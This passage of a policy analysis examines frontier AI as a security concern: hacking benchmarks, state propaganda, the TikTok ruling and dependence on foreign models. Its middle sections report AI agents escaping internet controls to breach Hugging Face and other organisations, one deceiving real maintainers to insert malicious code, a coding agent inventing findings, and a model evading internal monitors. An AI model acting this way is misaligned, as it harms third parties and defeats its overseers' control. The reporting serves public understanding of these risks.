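Here h₀ is the starting horizon, t is the number of months since the start, and d is the horizon's doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months, at which rate a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would give about 94 minutes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

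The estimates are rough. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can no longer tell where its limit lies. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, which suggests that one unusual model hasn't produced the trend. METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a software task models can complete, and AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from its work. Two organisations using different tasks thus found that programming and hacking ability grew at nearly the same rate, as we would expect from P1.

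### A network with no planted way in

AISI's next test, a network called Zero Energy, addressed some of the objections to the first. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with automated protection on its machines and much stronger controls than The Last Ones. Its builders didn't plant a route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 1 December 2026. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, less than many companies pay a security consultant for a day.

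According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI spent five months designing and building the test, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. They did this partly by doing original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

The conditions still favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better tools or human guidance would improve the results, so it calls them "a floor". The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that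 the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. That seems fair, since many real networks are less secure than the simulated one, though a competent security team might have stopped the attack.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

Three months before the Zero Energy results, OpenAI had reached a similar judgement about Astra by its own methods. Its Preparedness Framework sets the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

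- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 more recent flaws, and while working on them Astra found and exploited two previously unknown ones. In tests led by experts, it also defeated the protections of a hardened browser and operating system.

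OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what should follow, so the label alone is weak evidence. A company might underrate a model to avoid delays, or overrate it to advertise its power. Outside results support the label, however. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system. Irregular is a commercial tester, so the later AISI result is stronger evidence, although it came from a simulation.

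For P1, the most important fact about Astra is that it is a general-purpose product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to sell the general ability without the dangerous cyber ability, but it released a model with both, trained it to refuse harmful requests, and limited advanced cyber work to a smaller group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in twelve still got through.

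OpenAI also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Better filters may reduce these false alarms. But harmful and harmless uses are probably hard to tell apart, since even a company with OpenAI's resources had to choose between stopping some attackers and interrupting some paying customers.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

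In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that used its commercial coding agent, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the campaign had about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Human operators stepped in only for a few decisions. They had told the agent it was doing defensive security testing, a claim that is hard for a model to check because attacks and defensive tests look similar.

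Only a few of the intrusion attempts succeeded. The agent also exaggerated its findings and invented some, so the operators had to check its work. Most of the details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in how people saw its product, but a company trying to make its model sound formidable would be unlikely to report that the model made things up.

A year later, attackers no longer needed the skill to build such a system. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI agents through an attack and works with models from many suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool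 ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* adds that a Chinese-speaking attacker had combined ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude Code against three South Korean banks. An American product had helped someone attack companies in a third country, the sort of event that governments raise with each other.

Some reported figures make ARTEX sound more effective than it is. News reports of an attack on a backup service mentioned more than 2,250 customer organisations, but according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, this number counts attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 organisations that the attackers had compromised. In a separate case, the security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese espionage group had targeted more than 200 organisations and broken into at least nine. Attackers who can make attempts with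 this little effort may not mind failing most of the time.

The FBI also found that ARTEX users mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, because they cost little and rarely refused requests. Cheap general-purpose models are therefore useful for hacking too, which supports P1 but leaves less reason to single out frontier developers. Frontier models may also help hackers break into better-protected targets.

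### Intrusions by the developers' own agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only internally. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the agents reached Hugging Face's production database. They were looking for answers to their test, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

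According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they already had been. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the behaviour had first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, and that the company had missed several warning signs. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier weeks in which OpenAI might have prevented the attack.

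Hugging Face was the most serious case but not the only one. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Some of these cases involved no break-in, only agents using the internet in ways OpenAI hadn't intended. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports two disclosures by Anthropic and one each by Meta and Google, and says an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website in June.

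AISI, a government tester, had the same problem. On 28 July it noticed unusual traffic leaving its research systems. It had run one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, having deliberately switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived real people in the attempt. A volunteer maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI still can't say how far the agent understood that the people were real.

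Woodward and Rogoyski object to the claim that the models "went rogue", because it distracts from people's decisions to disable safeguards and trust a poorly isolated test environment. OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the models' own behaviour was also at fault. A security agency doesn't need to settle this dispute. On either account, a company's agents entered someone else's systems, so the agency would naturally ask the company for an explanation.

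Such incidents make a developer a possible source of attacks as well as a supplier of tools. When a customer misuses a model, the company can point to its terms of service and close the account. But no customer was involved in the Hugging Face breach, and the main model responsible wasn't on sale. Because a model can break into outside systems during testing, a company that screened every customer, or released nothing, could still cause an incident abroad.

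Companies can reduce this risk. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of it comes from poor containment, which any organisation can improve without changing the model. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls. It also built a test based on the incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to, so a good score on one test is only partly reassuring. Developers cannot stop running such tests, because they need to know what a model can do before they sell it.

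### Whether defenders gain as much

The same abilities help people protect their systems. British officials used frontier models in two pilot projects that helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, ITPro reports. Defenders also have the advantage of access to their own source code, and they may get a new model before the public does, as some large technology companies did with Mythos Preview.

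But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, as saying that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time government bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. That would still leave plenty of time for an attacker who needs three hours. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, which will be difficult for a hospital that can't switch off an old system while it tests an update.

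Attackers therefore seem to have the advantage for now, at least against organisations with old equipment and small security teams. The balance could shift as defenders also automate repairs and monitoring. In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that AI exploited existing gaps but didn't yet give attackers access to well-secured systems. The Zero Energy result makes the second point less certain, but the test had no defenders, so it can't show how well-equipped attackers would fare against well-equipped defenders.

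A model's value for cyber defence gives governments a reason not to ban it, but it also makes them care more about who controls it, because a state that uses the model to protect its own networks would be more exposed if access stopped. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and Narayan has called Britain's reliance on technology developed elsewhere a question of national security. In September 2026, according to TechRadar, Donald Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had finished. Britain had to work with the White House to keep its access. Even a company whose model could only repair software would face this interest, since governments would compete to have the model first and worry about losing it.

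## Persuasion and influence over the public

It is much harder to test whether a model has changed what a country thinks than whether it has taken control of a network. Some people worry that a model can change a person's mind in one conversation, and others that a hostile state will use models to run propaganda campaigns. Another worry is that the company itself could slant what hundreds of millions of people read, or come under pressure to do so. These dangers don't depend on each other. A propagandist who only needs cheap text can manage without a persuasive model, and a company could leave out facts its users would want to know even if its model persuades nobody in particular.

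### Persuasion in a single conversation

AISI has supported the largest experiments, which share a simple design. Participants rate how much they agree with a political statement, discuss it by text with a persuader, and rate it again. The researchers then compare their opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how conversations with 19 AI models changed the opinions of 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The most persuasive standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate comparison, a conversation with GPT-4o had 41 per cent more effect than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking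 to GPT-4o remained.

Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the replies of a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI would therefore still be widely available if a frontier developer withheld its most persuasive model.

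In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models beat them by 4.6 points. Many of the debaters then practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After practising, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the models.

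The models seem to have won because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

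This supports P1, because chatbots persuade people by giving them relevant information quickly, which is also why people use them. A developer can train its model to refuse campaign work, but it can't remove this source of persuasion without making its product worse.

In the last of the four experiments, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person than a neutral conversation did, while the model raised about 21 pence more, over three times the canvassers' increase. In separate experiments, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the share of people who signed real petitions rose by more than 10 points. It found no correlation between effects on attitudes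 and effects on behaviour, so the model that is best at changing opinions may not be the best at getting people to act.

Most of the persuasive effect wears off within months. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rate the issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Participants who returned from the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, whether or not they had donated the first time. By then neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. A single conversation could still matter if it took place the week before a vote.

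### Whether the effects would appear outside a survey

Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this reluctance might be the most important limit on AI persuasion.

Each participant also heard from only one persuader at a time. In an election, opponents, journalists and relatives respond, and if both sides use equally good models, much of the advantage probably cancels out. A model also has to reach people to persuade them, and for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how convincing it is.

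Warnings offer some protection against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies, totalling 3,208 participants, in which a short general warning made people harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade also reduced its effect. Labelling a message as written by AI does not appear to reduce its effect. A government could require campaigns to disclose their intent, but covert campaigns would ignore the rule.

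These limits apply mainly to someone who has to find an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without being paid to.

### Campaigns by hostile states

Much of the public evidence on AI propaganda comes from the developers, who can see what their users ask for. By mid-2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had described covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. Four reports from 2026 give more detail about how far such campaigns spread: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest impact) to 6. Category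 1 is activity that stays on one platform, and a campaign reaches Category 4 when mainstream media carry its material.

| Campaign | Reported by | Observed reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about US data centres and tariffs | OpenAI, June 2026 | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | Anthropic, September 2026 | About 1,000 fake accounts, no sign of reaching real communities | 2 |
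| Russian promotion of a supposed think tank | OpenAI, August 2026 | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Russian content farm linked to the Rybar network | OpenAI, February 2026 | One post with over 150,000 views | High 3 |
| Pro-Russian articles about Africa | OpenAI, February 2026 | Several African news websites published them | Low 4 |

The Rybar case comes close to a natural experiment. An operator had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827. Since the same model had written all the posts at once, the size of the audience probably explains most of the difference.

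A refusal by one company's model didn't stop a determined operator. In October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also described a wider programme that ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers. The campaign against Takaichi seems to have failed, though. OpenAI found no YouTube video from the campaign with more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108.

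AI seems to help more when the propagandist already has an audience. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users were preparing material for Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT. Some of the text was broadcast. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of these outlets' output involved its model, but one member of staff could now do the work of several editors. In Bangladesh, one person with 29 Claude accounts produced at least 300 false news stories. AI saved labour in these cases, even where its effect on the public is unknown.

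These figures measure reach, such as views and followers, but not whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. Developers also can't report campaigns that they fail to detect or that run entirely on someone else's model. They also have interests of their own. When OpenAI reported on Chinese posts against data centres, it was defending an industry it depends on, although it acknowledged that the posts exploited concerns Americans already had. The low ratings are still fairly credible, because a company that wanted to advertise its vigilance would have reason to exaggerate the danger.

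A state may act on an attempt to influence its public without waiting for proof that it worked. A foreign police official's plan to discredit a prime minister is a matter for intelligence services even if only four people watch the video. A developer that discovers such a plan and reports it to the authorities, as Anthropic says it does where appropriate, is then working with them. That brings the company close to level 1, though nobody has compelled it to act.

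### TikTok and the question of control

The propaganda reports and the experiments both concern what other people do with a model, so they help little in assessing the worry about the company itself. TikTok is a better test. Its recommendation system chooses which short videos people see, most of them made by other users. ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, controlled that system, and the US government feared that the Chinese government could use this control to obtain Americans' data or secretly change what they saw.

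Congress responded with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The act names China and three other countries as foreign adversaries and bans apps under their control, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney. From 19 January 2025, American companies could not lawfully distribute or maintain TikTok unless its US operation was separated from Chinese control. ByteDance had to give up control or lose the US market, which is compulsion at level 3. The measure was also explicitly international, because it depended on which country controlled the owner.

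TikTok, ByteDance and several video creators argued that the act violated the constitutional right to free speech. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it on both of the government's grounds, data collection and covert manipulation of content, according to the Free Speech Center's *TikTok v. Garland*. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and upheld the act a week later on narrower grounds, in an unsigned and unanimous opinion, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

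The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then asked whether the act targeted what people said on TikTok, because American courts judge laws about the content of speech very strictly. It found that the act did not. According to a summary of the ruling by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, Congress had singled out TikTok because China could get access to sensitive data about 170 million American users. The Court therefore applied a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The concern about data was enough to meet that test. The ruling's closing passage, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*, refers to TikTok's "data collection practices and relationship with a foreign adversary."

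The Court did not decide whether fear of slanted recommendations could justify such a law by itself. But the justices called Congress's concerns about data and foreign control "well-supported", and a company has few arguments left once a court accepts the government's account of the danger.

The sale took another year. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that TikTok transferred its US business to a joint venture controlled by American investors on 22 January 2026, one day before a ban was due to take effect. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together hold 45 per cent, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own nearly a third. ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). The joint venture is responsible for protecting American users' data, securing the algorithm and moderating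 content, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The deal changed who controlled the business but left foreign investors, including ByteDance, among its owners.

### What TikTok's experience means for an AI company

TikTok became a security matter because the US government didn't trust the state behind its owner, a worry close to Ding and Dafoe's "poisoned chalice". Nobody had to show that TikTok was an especially powerful technology. P2 is about abilities, so it doesn't cover this case.

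The reasoning about data applies easily to chatbots. People tell them about their health, work and quarrels, and a foreign government could learn at least as much from those conversations as from a list of videos. OpenAI's 2025 warning about DeepSeek was based on a similar distrust of the state behind a company.

The concern about control over content also applies to chatbots, perhaps more strongly, because a chatbot writes the answer itself, while TikTok's system chooses among videos that other people have made. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign uses the same few models, influence may pass to the suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. Outsiders can look for a slant by asking a chatbot the same question a thousand times, which is harder to do with a feed that differs for every user. But that test would catch a crude bias more easily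 than an omission.

If an American company runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, the conversations don't have to go to China, but the model's answers may still reflect its Chinese developer's choices. The Supreme Court's reasoning about data would be much weaker in that case, and a government would have to rely on the argument about content that the Court left open.

In the United States, the TikTok law gives no reason to act against American developers, since no foreign adversary controls them. Abroad, they are foreign companies subject to orders from Washington, so another government could use the same reasoning against them, but only if it regarded the United States as a possible adversary or feared what Washington might compel a company to do. The governments most likely to think so are mostly in countries where these products aren't officially available. OpenAI doesn't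 allow access to its models from China or Russia, and Anthropic blocks Iran.

AI developers would also find it hard to copy TikTok's remedy, a local joint venture that can store data and moderate videos in one country. Such a venture could run a chatbot locally, but the developer would already have shaped the model's answers in training. A government that distrusted the developer would want control of the weights and later training, and a frontier developer would probably rather leave a medium-sized market than hand those over.

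### Persuasion and hacking as grounds for state action

Governments have so far acted on hacking much more than on persuasion. The dispute over Fable in June 2026, for example, was about finding flaws in software. No known order against a frontier developer is based on the claim that its model is too persuasive, even though AISI researchers have run experiments and published papers on persuasion, measuring it as carefully as their colleagues have measured hacking.

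Persuasion leaves less evidence than a break-in, which partly explains the difference. A break-in has a victim, a date and often a traceable method, while a two-point shift in opinion months after a conversation is hard to notice outside an experiment and harder to blame on one company. Controls on the best models would also achieve less against persuasion. Anthropic found no influence campaign that used its Fable or Mythos models, and small open-weight models can already persuade fairly well, so an order to withhold the newest product would leave most propagandists with what they need.

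In the United States, a rule against a model because of the opinions it argues for would regulate content, so the government would have to meet strict scrutiny, which it avoided in the TikTok case. Officials can restrict a tool for breaking into computers without judging anyone's political views.

The TikTok law went further than anything the US government has done to a frontier developer over hacking. The June order lasted eighteen days, while ByteDance permanently lost control of its American business. Fear of influence can lead to severe measures when a distrusted state controls the service, and showing that the product is harmless may then do little to help the company.

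## Economic leverage and dependence

The US government rescued Avtex because US missiles needed a fibre that only Avtex made, although the company had no dangerous capabilities and no influence over the public. A frontier developer could become important to governments in the same way if enough banks, hospitals and ministries built their work on its model and couldn't quickly replace it. Its importance would then depend on how much its customers relied on the model as much as on what the model can do.

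### Cutting others off and watching them

Political scientists have studied this kind of power in older networks. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from the observation that international networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are and everyone then finds it hard to leave.

In 1973, European and American banks set up SWIFT, a messaging system for arranging international payments, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a rival system owned by a large New York bank. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year, and almost none of the banks could do without it.

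A state with authority over a hub can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect information from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

Besides authority over the hub, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other states off from the internet. It could get information from SWIFT and cut states off from it, but only if its allies agreed, since SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium.

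### Applying this to a hosted model

Suppose a ministry in an allied country uses a model hosted by an American company for its security work. The company can close the ministry's account, block its country or switch the model off for everyone, and the US government can order it to take any of these steps. The ministry's own government can't restore access, because it controls neither the company nor the model's weights.

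Buying the model through another firm gives little protection against a cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who used Fable and Mythos through the big cloud platforms lost access in June 2026 at the same time as everyone else, because the order bound the company that supplied the models. Local data centres don't solve the problem either. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, argues in its note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that hosting on French soil might help France negotiate with Washington but wouldn't prevent a cut-off.

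The chokepoint effect is therefore simpler here than with SWIFT, since Washington needs no ally's consent. It had seemed to lack a legal instrument, but in June it used export controls. The courts may still decide that it stretched those controls too far, but any such ruling would come after the models were switched off.

The panopticon effect arises because a hosted model runs on the company's servers, which have to process each request in readable form. If the ministry asks the model to check its software for flaws, the company receives both the software and the list of flaws. OpenAI could describe the planned campaign against Japan's Sanae Takaichi in detail because the planner had typed it into ChatGPT. A company could reconstruct a ministry's security work just as easily if it kept the records. Contracts can limit what it keeps, but the US government already has ways to demand data from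 internet companies and could probably use them on a model provider. A foreign security agency therefore has reason to worry even if nobody has misused its data.

### How concentrated the supply is

Woodward and Rogoyski take the best available figures from an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. The United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the computing capacity for frontier AI, according to an unaudited estimate, and their developers built all fifty of the highest-ranked models.

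It is harder to say how much anyone relies on these models. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that the EU estimates it depends on outside providers for over 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, but that figure covers far more than AI. According to Antena 3's Romanian report *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said that British companies had been testing the best model and hospitals piloting it when the Americans turned it off. Tests and pilots suggest that dependence was still at an early stage.

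The economic evidence is also inconclusive. Woodward and Rogoyski say that American developers earn increasing revenue from users abroad, but don't say how much. They do report that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, and that Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in May 2026. Investors evidently expect customers to come to rely on these products, but their investment isn't evidence that customers already do.

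### The company's leverage and its government's

A developer has some leverage of its own. It can raise prices, launch late in a country whose rules it dislikes, or refuse a customer. But every refusal costs it revenue and sends the customer to a competitor, so a company that wants to grow will rarely use this power against a whole country. A developer could also fail financially, since developers borrow far more than they earn, and its customers would then depend on whoever bought it.

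A home government has more leverage through the company than the company has itself, because the government doesn't bear most of the commercial cost and can give the same order to several companies at once. It can also restore access selectively. In late June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again before it lifted the restrictions on Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski expect states to face conditions for continued access, such as limits on technology cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted similar terms in its partnership with the United States.

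This is why a developer's good intentions do little to reassure foreign governments. Anthropic objected to the June order but obeyed it the same evening. A company can promise its customers that it will fight such an order in court, as Microsoft has promised in Europe, but a lawsuit takes longer than switching off a model. Sam Altman told the G7 leaders in June that the citizens of the free world make the rules and his company only develops the technology. He presumably meant to sound modest, but a European minister could also hear a reminder that only Americans elect the government that gives OpenAI its orders.

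The French Council gives two earlier examples that didn't involve AI. In October 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela, including the ability to open PDF documents, after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can't use American digital services. In both cases, companies had to help the American government apply pressure, even though products such as document readers aren't considered dangerous.

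These examples also limit what the argument can show about AI. If any American software supplier can become an instrument of sanctions, the problem isn't specific to frontier developers, and Adobe remained an ordinary business in most other respects. A frontier developer differs in degree, because its product may become harder to do without and its own government may worry about the product itself, as it did in June. The company can then be both an instrument of sanctions and a target of its government's concern.

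### A bank that loses its model

The harm from a cut-off depends on how long it lasts and on what the customer has prepared. Suppose a bank in an allied country uses a foreign hosted model to sort security alerts, review code and decide which flaws to patch first, and the supplier's government orders the supplier to stop serving foreigners. The June cut-off lasted eighteen days, so any estimate of the harm beyond the first weeks is an extrapolation.

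| Time since the cut-off | No fallback | Second hosted supplier | Stored open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Automated work stops midway and staff sort alerts by hand | Work resumes within hours if staff have practised the switch | Routine work resumes if the machines are ready |
| First month | Unreviewed code and unpatched flaws pile up | Some tools need adjusting, otherwise little loss | Routine work is normal, but the model misses more of the difficult flaws |
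| First year | The bank accepts new terms or rebuilds its security work | Little loss, unless the same government restricts this supplier too | The model ages while attackers get better ones |

On the first day the bank mostly loses time. Security firms that monitor clients' networks report that AI has cut the time needed to investigate an incident from hours to minutes. They sell such services, so they may overstate the improvement. If the claim is roughly right, the bank's investigations take hours again, and some of the attackers who used ARTEX needed less than three hours.

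After a month without a model, the losses depend on what it was used for. Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive security work, including sorting logs, setting patch priorities and reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model. The June order covered only two models, so a bank could probably have switched to an older one from the same company. The bank would also have to explain itself to its regulators. Compliance Week, a trade publication, now advises regulated firms to ask how quickly they could lose access to a model they depend on.

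Woodward and Rogoyski cite research which found that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after twelve months the bank would need 2^(−12/8), or about 35 per cent, of the original computing to match the model it lost. But training such a model is still a job for a specialist company, and attackers benefit from the same progress.

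A second hosted supplier is the cheapest protection, but if both suppliers are American, the US government can restrict both. In June OpenAI was also limiting GPT-5.6 to approved customers, under a separate arrangement. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight fallback. In practice the other producer country is China. A bank might use a Chinese supplier for translation, but few allied ministries would send one their source code.

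An open-weight model avoids that problem because the bank can run it without sending anything to the developer. The best test case for such a fallback so far is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. British and American government testers ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and completed it six or seven times. On 41 recent flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models achieved it for about twenty. These tests measured attack, but defenders use the same skill to find flaws, so the bank can expect a useful model that is clearly worse on hard problems.

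The bank would also need hardware to run Moonshot's model. Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised chips working together, which is more than most banks have idle. If the bank rents them from an American cloud provider, it has moved its dependence from the model to the machines. The bank should also download the weights before it needs them. In July there were reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could decide to withhold later ones.

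### How dependent states reacted

Many European politicians treated the June cut-off more as a warning about their countries' dependence than as a dispute with Anthropic. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation that depends on others for AI can be disconnected overnight. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure, as essential as electricity. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, demanded faster work on Dutch models and wrote that he wanted Fable back.

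At the G7 summit in Evian, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. He argued that wider access was therefore in the United States' own interest, according to Stargardter's Reuters report *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use restricted models. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* explains that France was worried about allies who needed such models to protect their energy, water, communications and health networks.

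Several delegations had already raised the scheme with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the order. The Next Web's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* contrasts this request with Europe's public talk of independence. The contrast is real but not very damning, because a government that will need years to build a replacement has good reason to ask for access now while it tries to become less dependent.

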